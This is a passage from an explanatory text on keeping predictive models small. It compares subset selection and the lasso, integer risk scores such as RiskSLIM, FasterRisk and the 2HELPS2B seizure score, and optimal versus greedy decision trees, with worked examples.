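The new simulations covered ten ratios between 0.05 and 6, with three levels of correlation between features and four patterns of true coefficients. Each method was tuned on a separate validation set as large as the training set. The table gives the ratio above which best subset selection predicted better than the lasso. The first two values come from simulations with moderately correlated features and equal true effects.

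| Cases | Features | Features with a real effect | Ratio at which best subset overtook the lasso | Time for best subset | Time for lasso |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 5 | 1.22 | 3.4 seconds | 0.002 seconds |
| 500 | 100 | 5 | 0.42 | about 120 minutes | 0.009 seconds |
| 50 | 1,000 | 5 | Often none up to 6 | about 126 minutes | 0.011 seconds |
| 100 | 1,000 | 10 | Often none up to 6 | about 144 minutes | 0.019 seconds |

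The lasso did better on noisy data because it shrinks its coefficients, which makes them less sensitive to chance. When the signal was strong, shrinkage mainly weakened real effects, so best subset selection did better. Stepwise selection performed about as well as best subset selection throughout. It had looked poor in the earlier study because Bertsimas and colleagues chose its number of terms with a statistical formula rather than validation data.

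The relaxed lasso gave the best results overall. It uses the lasso to choose features, then undoes some of the shrinkage:

$$\beta^{\text{relaxed}} = \gamma\, \beta^{\text{lasso}} + (1-\gamma)\, \beta^{\text{least squares}}$$

The second term is an ordinary regression on the chosen features, and $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. In the previous section's example, a penalty of 2.5 removed a useless feature but also cut a real coefficient from 5 to 2.5. With $\gamma = 0$, the relaxed lasso still leaves out the useless feature and restores the real coefficient to 5. In the simulations, the relaxed lasso's models were as small as those from best subset selection except when the signal was weak. The ordinary lasso kept many more features.

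These results may understate what best subset selection can do, because within the three-minute limit the solver proved only about 18 of every 50 models optimal in the 500-case setting, and fewer than two of every 50 with 1,000 features. The simulations also let each method choose the number of features that predicted best, so they do not show which method is best when a clinic requires five features. They suggest that stepwise selection is a sensible first method to try, since it produces a model of every size in under a second.

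### The hidden cost of choosing features

A model with three terms can overfit more than its size suggests if a computer chose those terms from a long list. Statisticians measure this with *degrees of freedom*, the effective number of parameters that a procedure uses to fit the data:

$$\text{df} = \frac{1}{\sigma^2} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \operatorname{Cov}(\hat{y}_i, y_i)$$

Here $\hat{y}_i$ is the fitted value for case $i$ and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. The total grows as the fitted values follow the noise in the outcomes more closely. An ordinary regression on three features chosen in advance has three degrees of freedom.

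In a simulation with 20 cases and ten features, Tibshirani found that best subset selection used about nine degrees of freedom for models that averaged just under three features. On average, total squared error is higher on new outcomes than on the training data by $2\sigma^2$ times the degrees of freedom. With a noise variance of 1, the gap is about 0.9 per case for the searched model, compared with 0.3 for three features chosen in advance. The lasso's degrees of freedom equal the average number of features it selects, because shrinkage exactly offsets the degrees of freedom added by the search.

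The number of degrees of freedom added by searching for the best features depends on how clear the choice is. Tibshirani calculated this number for 100 uncorrelated features, using the penalised form of best subset selection. When no feature had any effect, the search added up to 48 degrees of freedom, with the peak at about 32 selected features. When ten features had very strong effects, selecting ten added almost none, because the procedure picked the same ten every time. Selecting five added more than 30, since many sets of five fitted about equally well. A limit well below the number of features that matter can therefore make training error especially misleading, so the builder should judge the finished model on data not used to choose its terms.

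Best subset selection is also sensitive to bad records. Thompson notes that a single contaminated case, such as one with a misplaced decimal point, can change the result by any amount. *Robust subset selection* proposes choosing cases as well as features, by fitting a model with at most $k$ features to the $h$ cases it fits best and ignoring the rest. Someone should check whether the ignored cases were errors or unusual patients.

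### From coefficients to points

Even a five-term regression is awkward to use by hand if its coefficients are numbers like 0.83. A *risk score* replaces them with a few whole-number points and converts the total into a probability. CHADS₂, a score for stroke risk, gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or over, and two for a previous stroke or mini-stroke. The predicted risk rises from 1.9 percent at a total of 0 to 18.2 percent at 6. A panel of experts chose the items and their points.

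Model builders working from data often fit a regression and round the coefficients. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2022) show in *FasterRisk* how rounding can go wrong, using a lasso model whose largest coefficients are 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15. Rounding gives 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. The first feature then counts the same as the second, although its coefficient was 67 percent larger. The last three disappear, though together they mattered about as much as the second. The heavy penalty needed to get a short model had also made the coefficients too small before rounding.

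Scaling the coefficients up before rounding preserves their proportions better. Multiplying them by 3.45 and rounding gives 5, 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1. But if the builder converts the total into a probability as before, the predictions become too extreme. For a patient with only the first feature, in a model whose constant is zero, the original coefficient of 1.45 gives a risk of 81 percent, while five points give 99.3 percent.

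### RiskSLIM

Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, avoid rounding by searching directly for the best points. In their experiments, their method, RiskSLIM, solved this problem:

$$\min_{w} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\!\left(1 + e^{-y_i (w_0 + w^\top x_i)}\right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|w\|_0 \leq k, \;\; w_j \in \{-5, \ldots, 5\}$$

The outcome $y_i$ is $+1$ if the event happened and $-1$ if it did not, $w_j$ is the number of points for feature $j$, and $w_0$ is a whole-number constant. Fitting the model means minimising the *logistic loss*, which is high for confident mistakes. For a prediction of 90 percent, the loss is about 0.11 if the event happens and 2.30 if it does not. The full objective also includes a penalty on the number of terms, but Ustun and Rudin set it to one millionth so that the limit $k$ controls the model's size.

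An earlier method, SLIM, minimises the number of wrong yes-or-no decisions. Rudin and Ustun explain in *Optimized Scoring Systems* that SLIM optimises a score for one balance between true and false positives, while RiskSLIM produces risk estimates. A hospital using a RiskSLIM score can therefore decide after the score is built how high a risk calls for action.

Builders can add other rules, such as allowing only one of two overlapping features or requiring any score that includes sex to also include high blood pressure. If the solver proves a score optimal and it still performs badly on the training data, the builder knows the rules are too strict for the features available. With a rounded regression, the rounding could be the cause instead.

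#### Cutting planes and branch and bound

Calculating the logistic loss for every possible set of points would take too long, so RiskSLIM approximates the loss with tangent planes, called *cuts*. Because the loss is convex, a cut never rises above it. The highest of several cuts for a given set of points is therefore a simple lower bound on the loss, which the solver can use without going back to the data.

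To see how cuts and branch and bound work together, suppose a score has one feature worth $w$ points, where $w$ is between 0 and 5, and the loss is $(w - 2.4)^2$. The solver starts with cuts at $w = 1$ and $w = 4$.

1. The two cuts cross at 2.5, where the estimated loss is lowest. Since 2.5 is not a whole number, the solver splits the problem into "2 or less" and "3 or more".
2. In the first part, the estimate is lowest at 2. The solver calculates the true loss there, 0.16, and adds a cut.
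3. In the second part, the estimate is lowest at 3, where the true loss is 0.36. The cut at 3 slopes upwards, so no larger value can do better, and the solver discards this part.
4. The cut at 2 shows that no smaller value can beat 0.16, which proves that two points is the best choice.

The usual cutting-plane method solves the whole-number problem to completion after every new cut, which takes longer as cuts accumulate. On simulated data with 50,000 cases and 20 features, it stalled at the 86th round and still had a poor score after six hours. Ustun and Rudin instead add cuts during a single branch-and-bound search. On the same data, their method found a good score in nine minutes and the best one in just under four hours. It uses the data mainly to calculate cuts, so its running time grows only in proportion to the number of cases, and the number of features limits it more.

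#### How much accuracy rounding loses

Ustun and Rudin compared RiskSLIM with rounding on six public datasets, allowing at most five features and from −5 to 5 points for each. Each cell of the table gives the cross-validated calibration error (the average gap between predicted and observed risk), followed by the cross-validated AUC. For the "polished pool", they rounded 1,100 regressions, adjusted the points one at a time until the loss stopped falling, and kept the best points score.

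| Prediction | Simple rounding | Scaling, then rounding | Polished pool | RiskSLIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 10.5% / 0.787 | 19.5% / 0.813 | 3.1% / 0.854 | 2.6% / 0.854 |
| Breast cancer | 10.5% / 0.832 | 16.2% / 0.846 | 7.1% / 0.841 | 5.0% / 0.843 |
| Poisonous mushroom | 22.1% / 0.890 | 8.0% / 0.951 | 4.6% / 0.986 | 1.8% / 0.989 |
| Rearrest | 7.3% / 0.555 | 24.2% / 0.692 | 1.4% / 0.676 | 2.4% / 0.699 |
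| Spam email | 15.0% / 0.620 | 29.5% / 0.875 | 16.3% / 0.913 | 11.7% / 0.928 |
| Response to a sales call | 2.6% / 0.574 | 11.2% / 0.700 | 1.3% / 0.760 | 1.3% / 0.760 |

Simple rounding produced poor rankings when it turned small coefficients into zeros. On the sales data, it removed every feature from the final model and gave everyone the same risk. Scaling the coefficients before rounding preserved more of the ranking but usually made the predicted probabilities much less accurate. If a hospital starts treatment above a stated risk, such a score can put many patients on the wrong side of that threshold even when it ranks them well.

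RiskSLIM's lead over the polished pool was much smaller, and it had no lead on the sales data. Most of the benefit therefore came from taking the loss into account when choosing the points, which careful rounding can also do. After 20 minutes, RiskSLIM had proved its score optimal only on the breast cancer and mushrooms datasets. On the other four, the optimality gap was still between 3.5 and 27.8 percent.

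A strict limit on terms and points also makes it easier to trust training results, provided there are enough cases. Rudin and Carlson give a bound for choosing one model from a finite family $\mathcal{F}$. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, every model in the family satisfies

$$\text{true error} \;\leq\; \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln|\mathcal{F}| + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

In the income data, there are about 7.7 trillion possible scores that use at most five of the 36 features, give each feature between −5 and 5 points, and have a constant between −100 and 100. With 32,561 cases and $\delta = 0.05$, the last term of the bound is only 2.2 percentage points, however many scores the computer tried. For the breast cancer data, with 14 features and 961 cases, it is 12 percentage points, so the bound gives little reassurance.

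### FasterRisk

Liu and colleagues designed FasterRisk to produce scores in minutes on a laptop, without a commercial solver, but it does not prove that the scores are optimal. It works in three steps.

The first step is a *beam search* for a good model with at most $k$ features and decimal coefficients. The program tries each feature alone and keeps the ten best one-feature models. It then tries adding every remaining feature to each of those, refits the most promising, and keeps the ten best two-feature models. It repeats this until the models have $k$ features. Stepwise selection keeps only one model at each stage, so it cannot undo a poor early choice. Beam search reduces that risk but does not remove it, because two features that help only in combination may never enter any of the ten models kept.

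The second step collects alternative models so that users have several scores to choose from. The program removes one feature from the best model, tries others in its place, and keeps each new model whose loss is at most 30 percent higher.

The third step turns the coefficients into points. For each model, the program usually tries 20 multipliers, from 1 up to the value that makes the largest coefficient equal to 5. It multiplies the coefficients and rounds them one at a time, choosing each rounding to limit the increase in loss. It then keeps the multiplier $m$ that gives the lowest loss and divides by it when converting points into risk:

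$$P(\text{event}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_0 + w^\top x)/m}}$$

Dividing the point total by the multiplier corrects the extreme predictions that scaling caused in the earlier example. With a multiplier of 3.45, a total of five points again gives a risk of 81 percent. The user never sees the multiplier, because it affects only the table that converts totals into risks.

One of the resulting scores estimates the risk that a breast lesion is malignant. It gives 4 points for an irregular shape, 2 for a spiculated (spiky) margin, 3 for an age of 60 or over, −2 for an oval shape and −5 for a circumscribed (well-defined) margin. A 65-year-old whose lesion has an irregular shape and a circumscribed margin scores 2, which corresponds to a 50 percent risk. A 50-year-old with the same findings scores −1, which corresponds to a 28.6 percent risk. The conversion table implies a multiplier of about 3.3, so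 each point raises the odds by a factor of about 1.36. The score's AUC on test data was 0.853. An alternative score, which replaced the oval-shape term with a point for being 45 or over, reached 0.859. Because the two AUCs are so close, a doctor could choose between the scores on medical grounds.

Liu and colleagues compared FasterRisk with RiskSLIM on six datasets, with a limit of 15 minutes per model. RiskSLIM finished at every model size on the breast cancer data. It ran out of time above seven features on the mushroom data, four on income, three on bank marketing, two on the COMPAS rearrest data and one on the FICO credit data. FasterRisk was generally much faster and had a higher AUC, with the largest differences on COMPAS and FICO, where many features are highly correlated. RiskSLIM still performed worse when given an hour.

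Liu and colleagues attribute FasterRisk's higher accuracy to the multiplier, which gives it more scores to choose from. The comparison therefore does not show that beam search finds better answers to RiskSLIM's own problem. RiskSLIM is still the better choice when a builder needs proof that no permitted score fits better, or has to impose unusual rules.

Tuning also missed a model size in the experiments. On the breast cancer data, none of the penalty settings tried for two of the rounding methods produced a ten-feature score.

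### A seizure score in intensive care

Most seizures in intensive care cause no convulsions, so staff need an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity, to detect them. *Adult Critical Care Electroencephalography Monitoring for Seizures* cites a review of more than 20,000 critically ill patients in which continuous EEG found such seizures in about 16 percent. But monitoring is expensive, and *Optimization of continuous EEG monitoring in the inpatient setting* warns that long recordings for some patients can leave others without access.

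Struck and colleagues used RiskSLIM to build a score, 2HELPS2B, that helps staff decide how long to monitor each patient. Hsiao, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units*, list its six items:

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Brief rhythmic bursts that may be seizure activity | 2 |
| Any of three repeating patterns: lateralised periodic discharges, bilateral independent periodic discharges or lateralised rhythmic delta activity | 1 |
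| Isolated epileptic-type spikes or sharp waves | 1 |
| A repeating pattern faster than two cycles per second | 1 |
| Extra rhythmic, sharp or fast activity on top of a repeating pattern | 1 |
| A history of seizures | 1 |

The total converts into a risk of seizure as follows:

| Total | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | under 5% | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

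These risks are the logistic function of the total minus 3:

$$P(\text{seizure}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{total} - 3)}}$$

For a patient with a history of seizures and isolated spikes, the total is 2 and the predicted risk is $1/(1 + e^{1})$, or 26.9 percent. RiskSLIM has no multiplier, so every point multiplies the odds by $e$, about 2.7. An item that only doubles the odds has to be rounded up to one point or left out.

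Staff calculate the total from the first hour of recording. The recommended minimum is one hour of monitoring for a total of 0, 12 hours for a total of 1, and 24 hours for 2 or more.

Several studies have validated the score on continuous EEG. Hsiao and colleagues tested it on routine recordings, which usually last 20 to 30 minutes and are available in more hospitals. They reviewed 670 recordings from a medical intensive care unit in Taiwan and excluded 26 that already showed a seizure. A seizure followed within 24 hours for 12.0 percent of the recordings that scored 1, almost exactly the predicted 11.9 percent, and for all of those that scored 4 or more, though there were only five. None of the 86 recordings followed by a seizure within 24 hours scored 0.

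The close match at a total of 1 is weaker evidence than it looks. The Taiwanese study counted convulsive seizures, while the original score predicts seizures that show up on continuous EEG, many of them without outward signs. Staff could have missed silent seizures in patients with low totals. The score may still rank patients well in this setting, where a cut-off of 2 worked best. *Association of the 2HELPS2B Score With Impaired Recovery of Consciousness* (2026) relates the score to recovery of consciousness and death in hospital. The table above gives only the risk of a seizure, so estimating the risk of these other outcomes would need separate conversion tables, even if higher totals go with worse outcomes.

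A score with whole-number points can still be unusable at the bedside if staff cannot obtain its inputs. Adding up the six items takes seconds, but five of them require an EEG and someone trained to read it. The two-point item, for example, covers bursts faster than four cycles per second that contain at least six regular waves and last from half a second to just under ten seconds. In the Taiwanese study, a general neurologist reported each recording and an epilepsy specialist reviewed it later, and they found these bursts in only three of the 670 recordings. A hospital without such readers could not use the score, and a longer one based on facts already in the patient's chart might suit it better. Limits on terms and points do not account for this, so before the search begins, the builder has to decide which features staff can obtain.

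## How can a decision tree be held to a fixed size?

Unlike a points score, which has one obvious measure of size, its number of terms, a decision tree has several, such as its depth and its number of leaves. Limiting one of these only partly limits the others. The result also depends on how thoroughly the computer searches within the limit, because the standard method can use eight leaves for a task that needs only four.

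### Greedy trees and pruning

CART and most other standard methods build trees greedily. The program tries a question for every feature and cut-off, picks the one that best separates the outcomes, divides the cases by their answers, and repeats the process in each group. Because it never goes back to change an earlier question, building a tree takes little longer than sorting the data.

To compare questions, CART usually measures how mixed the outcomes are in each group. For a group of $n$ cases in which a share $p$ had the outcome, the weighted Gini impurity is

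$$n\left(1 - p^2 - (1-p)^2\right)$$

Impurity is zero when all the cases had the same outcome and highest when the outcomes are evenly mixed. Counting errors would be simpler but can miss useful questions. Suppose 20 of 100 patients die, and a question splits the patients into two groups of 50, with 18 deaths in one and two in the other. Most patients in both groups survive, so the tree still predicts survival for everyone and makes the same 20 errors. But the impurity falls from 32 to 26.9, which shows the question was informative.

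Even with this measure, a greedy program can start badly. Take the earlier case of two drugs that each work alone but cancel each other out, and suppose 20 patients have these results:

| Drugs taken | Patients under 50 | Patients 50 or over | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 4 | None recovered |
| Only A | 4 | 1 | All recovered |
| Only B | 4 | 1 | All recovered |
| Both | 1 | 4 | None recovered |

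The impurity starts at 10. Splitting on either drug gives two groups in which half the patients recovered, so the impurity stays at 10. Splitting on age gives two groups that each divide eight to two, which lowers it to 6.4. The greedy program therefore splits on age first. To classify everyone correctly, it must then split on both drugs within each age group, which takes eight leaves. A tree without age would need only four. A second misleading feature could double the size again. Van der Linden and colleagues cite a 1974 proof that greedy trees can be arbitrarily larger than optimal ones.

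Cost-complexity pruning, the usual remedy for overgrown trees, cannot fix a bad first question. It starts from the full tree and removes the branch whose removal adds the least error per leaf saved. Here, replacing everything below one age group with a single leaf adds two errors, or 10 percentage points, and saves three leaves. That is 3.3 points per leaf, the smallest increase available. The ratio is the same for both age groups, so they collapse at the same penalty per leaf, and the tree shrinks from eight leaves to two. No penalty produces the perfect four-leaf tree, because pruning removes questions from the bottom and never changes the one at the top.

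Cross-validation then chooses among the penalties at which the tree changes. Van der Linden and colleagues took the penalty with the lowest error. They also tried a version of the one-standard-error rule, which produced much smaller trees on noisy data but less accurate ones in other experiments. They advise against tuning a greedy tree's depth instead of its penalty. Tuning depth produced larger trees and, when the trees could grow deep, clearly lower accuracy.

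### What each limit guarantees

Suppose a clinic wants a decision tree with at most eight leaves. A maximum depth of three guarantees this, and no patient faces more than three questions. But it rules out some eight-leaf trees that the clinic might prefer, such as one that classifies most patients with two questions and asks five about a small, difficult group. A limit of eight leaves allows that tree, but it also allows a path of seven questions.

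Requiring each leaf to contain at least 12.5 percent of the cases also limits the tree to eight leaves. With 1,000 patients, the risk estimate in each leaf is based on at least 125 of them, but the tree cannot give a high-risk group of 50 its own leaf.

These limits hold on any dataset and with any search method. A charge of $\lambda$ per leaf guarantees much less. If a single leaf has an error rate of $e_0$, it costs $e_0 + \lambda$ in total, while a tree with $k$ leaves costs at least $k\lambda$ even if it makes no errors. The tree with the lowest cost therefore satisfies

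$$k \leq 1 + \frac{e_0}{\lambda}$$

With an $e_0$ of 20 percent and a $\lambda$ of 0.01, the tree can have at most 21 leaves. The actual number depends on the data.

Setting a penalty of $\lambda = 1/k$ per leaf is a poor way to limit a tree to $k$ leaves, because it can rule out a perfect tree of that size. Van der Linden and colleagues point out that Lin and colleagues set the penalty this way in their 2020 experiments with GOSDT, a program that searches for optimal trees. For a limit of ten leaves, the penalty is 0.1 per leaf, so a perfect ten-leaf tree has a total penalty of 1.0. With two possible outcomes, a single leaf is wrong at most half the time, so its error rate plus penalty is at most 0.6. The program minimises this sum, so it rejects the perfect tree in favour of one that makes the same prediction for everyone.

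Much smaller trees lose in the same way. When the outcomes are evenly balanced, a five-leaf tree beats the single leaf only if its error is below 10 percent. If 12 percent of patients die, the single leaf has an objective value of 0.22, so a two-leaf tree needs an error below 2 percent to beat it, and a three-leaf tree loses even if it makes no errors.

The inequality above gives a better value because any penalty per leaf just over $e_0/k$ rules out trees with more than $k$ leaves. For ten leaves and balanced outcomes, that penalty is just over 0.05. A ten-leaf tree then scores worse than a single leaf unless its error is below 5 percent. A penalty large enough to guarantee the limit therefore excludes many useful trees within it, so a builder with a firm limit should use a program that accepts the limit directly.

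### Searching all the trees within a budget

An *optimal decision tree* is one that a program has proved to have the best training objective among all trees within a given size limit or penalty. Checking every tree would take far too long, so the fastest programs use dynamic programming, which breaks the problem into smaller ones. This works because once the first question divides the cases, the best way to continue in one group does not depend on the other.

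Let $L(D, d)$ be the lowest cost of any tree for a group of cases $D$ that asks at most $d$ more questions on each path. With a charge of $\lambda$ per leaf,

$$L(D,d) = \min\left\{ \lambda + \frac{m(D)}{n},\;\; \min_f \left[ L(D_f,\, d-1) + L(D_{\bar f},\, d-1) \right] \right\}$$

The first option is to stop with a leaf, which misclassifies the $m(D)$ cases in the group that have the less common outcome. Here $n$ is the number of cases in the whole dataset. The second option is to ask the best question $f$, which divides the group into $D_f$ (yes) and $D_{\bar f}$ (no), and then solve each part with one fewer question. When $d = 0$, only the first option remains.

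For the 20 patients, take a depth limit of two and a charge of 0.05, the same as the cost of one error.

1. A single leaf for everyone makes ten errors and costs 0.05 + 0.50 = 0.55.
2. The solver tries drug A as the first question. Ten patients took it, and five of them recovered. For this group, a leaf costs 0.30, and asking about age costs 0.20 (two leaves and two errors). Asking about drug B costs only 0.10, because it separates the outcomes perfectly. The ten patients who did not take drug A give the same figures, so the whole tree costs 0.20.
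3. The solver considers age as the first question. In each age group, a leaf makes two errors and costs 0.15, while any further question means at least two leaves and a cost of at least 0.10. The two groups together therefore cost at least 0.20. That cannot beat the tree already found, so the solver drops age without trying a second question.
4. The same reasoning rules out any improvement from starting with drug B. The four-leaf tree that starts with drug A is optimal.

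Besides using a bound, as in the third step, solvers save work by storing their results. The patients who took both drugs form the same group whether the question about A or B comes first, so the solver needs to analyse them only once for each remaining budget. Five questions can be asked in 120 orders that all lead to the same group.

When the number of leaves is limited instead of penalized, the recursion divides the leaves still allowed between the two groups created by a split. For eight leaves, it tries one for the first group and seven for the second, then two and six, and so on.

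The main solvers give the builder different controls:

| Solver | Controls on size |
|---|---|
| GOSDT | Charge per leaf, which a depth limit can accompany |
| MurTree | Maximum number of questions and maximum depth |
| STreeD | Maximum depth, maximum number of questions, charge per leaf or minimum leaf size |

A tree of yes-or-no questions has one more leaf than it has questions, so someone who wants at most eight leaves can limit MurTree or STreeD to seven questions. In GOSDT, they can use a depth limit of three or a large penalty on leaves, with the drawbacks described above.

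An older approach uses mixed-integer optimisation, as for best subset selection. Kapteyn and Willcox (2020), in *From Physics-Based Models to Predictive Digital Twins via Interpretable Machine Learning*, used trees from this line of work, with a penalty for each question, to judge a drone's structural condition from its sensors so that it could switch to gentler manoeuvres if damaged. The number of integer variables grows exponentially with the depth of the tree, so Kapteyn and Willcox point to a local search that takes only slightly longer than CART. This search usually finds a tree close to the best one but does not prove that the tree is optimal.

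### Optimal and greedy trees on 109 datasets

Researchers disagreed for years about whether the extra search improves predictions. A 2017 comparison found optimal trees one to two percentage points more accurate than CART, while a 2021 comparison often found them less accurate. Van der Linden and colleagues attribute the conflict mainly to differences in how the studies limited tree size. The 2017 study gave both methods the same depth limit. The 2021 study let CART grow to a depth of 30 but set GOSDT's penalty on leaves so high that its trees averaged no more than 3.4 leaves on any dataset.

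Van der Linden and colleagues compared STreeD with CART on 109 public datasets, each with two possible outcomes and between 250 and about 89,000 cases. They split each dataset into training and test data in five ways and tuned both methods by cross-validation. When both methods had the same depth limit, STreeD's optimal trees were more accurate than CART's by 1.3 percentage points at a depth of three, 1.6 at four and 1.7 at five. Without a depth limit, CART was slightly more accurate than the optimal trees of depth five, but its trees were about five times as large.

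The size of the advantage varies between datasets. When the researchers repeated the comparison with balanced accuracy, which gives both outcomes equal weight, optimal trees of depth five were 0.9 points better on average, but CART had the better average rank. Large gains on a few datasets raised the optimal trees' average despite small losses on many others. Balanced accuracy matters for rare outcomes such as deaths, because plain accuracy mostly reflects the patients who survive.

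More data does not remove the need for a good search. One simulation generated outcomes from a tree with eight leaves and a depth of three. With more than about 1,000 training cases, STreeD reached 100 percent accuracy with eight leaves. CART needed 11 leaves, and its accuracy levelled off at 98 percent when it was limited to a depth of four, one more than the true tree. Even with a thorough search, trees suit some problems badly. When the outcome depended on a weighted sum of features, CART without a depth limit was more accurate than the depth-limited optimal trees, although its trees were much larger. A points score might be a better choice for such data.

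The two methods also worked best with different training objectives. CART did best with Gini impurity or a similar measure, while optimal trees did best when they minimised the number of errors directly. Both differences were statistically significant. CART needs impurity as a guide because it chooses each question without evaluating the ones that follow, whereas a solver that compares finished trees can use their error counts.

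Optimal trees still need tuning within their size limit. On small datasets, untuned optimal trees of depth three overfitted more than greedy trees of the same depth, and tuning removed this disadvantage. The five tuning methods gave similar accuracy, but tuning the depth was by far the fastest. Trying more candidate values mostly made the trees smaller, not more accurate. A clinic with a limit of eight leaves can therefore cross-validate every size from one to eight leaves and keep the one that predicts best.

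### Comparing methods across a range of sizes

A comparison at one size limit can favour either method, depending on the limit. Van der Linden and colleagues therefore introduced the area under the size-error curve, which averages the test error over all limits from one leaf to $s$ leaves:

$$\text{SE-AUC}_s = \frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s}\left(1 - \text{acc}_i\right)$$

Here $\text{acc}_i$ is the highest accuracy achieved with up to $i$ leaves. If a larger tree predicts worse than a smaller one, the smaller tree's accuracy is used for both sizes. If a method produces no tree of a certain size, the accuracy for that size is interpolated linearly between the nearest sizes.

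If the errors in the example of 20 patients also held for new patients, the best trees with one, two, three and four leaves would have errors of 50, 20, 20 and 0 percent, an average of 22.5 percent. Pruning the greedy tree gives only trees with one, two and eight leaves. A straight line between the errors of the two-leaf and eight-leaf trees would give 16.7 percent at three leaves and 13.3 percent at four, for an average of 25 percent. This makes the greedy method look better than it is, because no three-leaf tree for these patients has an error below 20 percent.

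Across the 109 datasets, with sizes up to 16 leaves, optimal trees that minimised errors had a significantly lower average error than CART. In the three datasets plotted, the advantage was largest at strict size limits and shrank as both methods reached the point where more leaves no longer helped. An optimal search is therefore most useful to people who need very small trees.

### Running time and yes-or-no features

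Finding an optimal tree is NP-hard. In the worst case, the running time of dynamic programming grows exponentially with the size of the tree and the number of features, but only linearly with the number of cases. On simulated data, STreeD found optimal trees of depth three within minutes for up to 300 features and a million cases. At depth four, it handled about 250 features with 100,000 cases, or about 150 with a million. Beyond those limits, it needed more than two hours. Van der Linden and colleagues regard depths above five as hard to reach.

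These feature counts represent fewer measurements than they appear to, because most fast solvers accept only yes-or-no features. A number like age becomes a series of questions, such as whether the patient is over 40 or over 50. The researchers cut each numeric feature at ten points, so 25 measurements could become 250 features. The solver proves that its tree is the best for those cut-offs, but a tree with a cut-off between them might be better.

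A newer solver, ConTree, works directly on the original numbers. It finished 92 of the 109 datasets within the 24-hour limit. On those, optimal trees were more accurate than CART by 1.2 points at depth three and 1.4 points at depth four. These differences were close to the main results but not statistically significant. For large problems, van der Linden and colleagues suggest having an expert select or construct a few meaningful features before the search.

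### SPLIT

A full search spends much of its time on questions near the bottom of the tree. Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second*, found that greedy choices there are close to optimal, while greedy choices near the top lose accuracy. Their method, SPLIT, searches all combinations of questions down to a chosen *lookahead depth* and assumes greedy choices below it. After choosing the upper questions, it replaces the greedy branches with optimal ones.

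For the 20 patients, a lookahead of one question is enough. SPLIT tries each possible first question and completes the tree greedily. If the first question is about drug A, the greedy step picks drug B next, and the tree makes no errors. If the first question is about age, no further question looks useful, so the tree stops at two leaves with four errors. SPLIT therefore puts drug A at the top. If recovery depended on three drugs in the same way, a lookahead of one could fail, because neither of the remaining drugs would look useful on its own after the first question.

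Babbar and colleagues mostly used a total depth of five and a lookahead of two. At this depth, the theoretical saving over a full search grows with the square of the number of features. On bicycle rental data, GOSDT took about 1,000 seconds and SPLIT about 10, with similar results on test data. A variant called LicketySPLIT, which looks one question ahead at every step, usually took about one second. For very small trees, all three methods finished in about a second, so SPLIT had no advantage.

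SPLIT does not prove that its tree is optimal, but the tree's training objective is never worse than that of a fully greedy tree built under the same constraints. SPLIT penalizes each leaf and limits depth, but only the depth limit guarantees a maximum number of leaves. The same approach also speeds up the much larger task of listing all near-optimal trees.

### Short paths for the highest-risk cases

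Staff who act on a prediction may care less about the tree's size than about how quickly it identifies the patients in most danger. *Falling Trees* (Babbar, Boner and colleagues, 2026) presents a type of tree designed for this purpose. Wherever one answer leads to a leaf and the other leads to more questions, the risk in that leaf must be at least as high as in every leaf further down. For example, if the first question sends some patients straight to a leaf with a 70 percent risk, no later leaf can have a risk above 70 percent.

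GRAVITree limits the tree's depth and sets a minimum leaf size. It penalizes each question where both answers lead to further questions, rather than penalizing each leaf. A high penalty turns the tree into a *falling rule list*, in which every question gives at least one group of patients a final prediction.

The rule about falling risks also makes the search faster. Suppose the most recent leaf has a risk of 60 percent, and a candidate question would create a group with a risk of 70 percent. However the tree divides that group, at least one of the resulting leaves will have a risk of 70 percent or more, so the algorithm can discard the question immediately.

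The researchers tested falling trees on MGH, a new clinical dataset with 5,000 cases and 28 features, and compared them with ordinary trees with a penalty for each leaf. The table shows averages over all the near-optimal models of each type. "Positive" cases are those that had the outcome.

| Model | Questions per positive case | Positive cases missed | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trees | 3.05 | 2.6% | 3.1% |
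| Falling trees | 2.01 | 2.5% | 6.1% |
| Falling rule lists | 1.22 | 2.8% | 23.2% |

Falling trees needed about one question fewer for each positive case, but their overall error was twice as high. They missed about the same share of positive cases, so nearly all of the roughly 30 additional errors per 1,000 cases were false alarms. Whether that is acceptable depends on what follows an alarm. A faster decision may be worth an extra blood test, but not an unnecessary operation. The rule lists were shorter still, but they misclassified almost a quarter of all cases.

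Whether falling trees or ordinary trees asked fewer questions for positive cases depended partly on the penalty the researchers chose for each leaf of the ordinary trees. They compared the two on four datasets: two on rearrest, the FICO credit data and one on income. With a penalty of 0.005, ordinary trees needed fewer questions on all four. With a penalty of 0.002, the ordinary trees were larger, and falling trees needed fewer questions on all four. The researchers acknowledge that the different objectives make a direct comparison difficult.

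In a second medical test, Babbar and colleagues predicted deaths in intensive care from the worst measurements in each patient's first 24 hours. They used MIMIC-III, a public database of hospital records, and selected four falling trees with a maximum depth of four. The trees with zero, one, two and three branching questions were right for 66, 69, 71 and 69 percent of test patients. XGBoost, which combines many trees, reached 73 percent with the same yes-or-no features and 78 percent with the original numbers. Converting the measurements to yes-or-no features therefore lowered XGBoost's accuracy by five points, more than the two-point gap between XGBoost and the best falling tree on the same features.

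A hospital could not use the risks in these trees without correcting them. The original data contained 3,148 patients who died and 27,090 who survived, and the researchers removed most of the survivors so that the two groups were the same size. This raised the risk shown in every leaf. A leaf that shows a risk of 80 percent in the balanced data corresponds to about 32 percent among the original patients.

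## How can a neural network be held to a stated level of sparsity?

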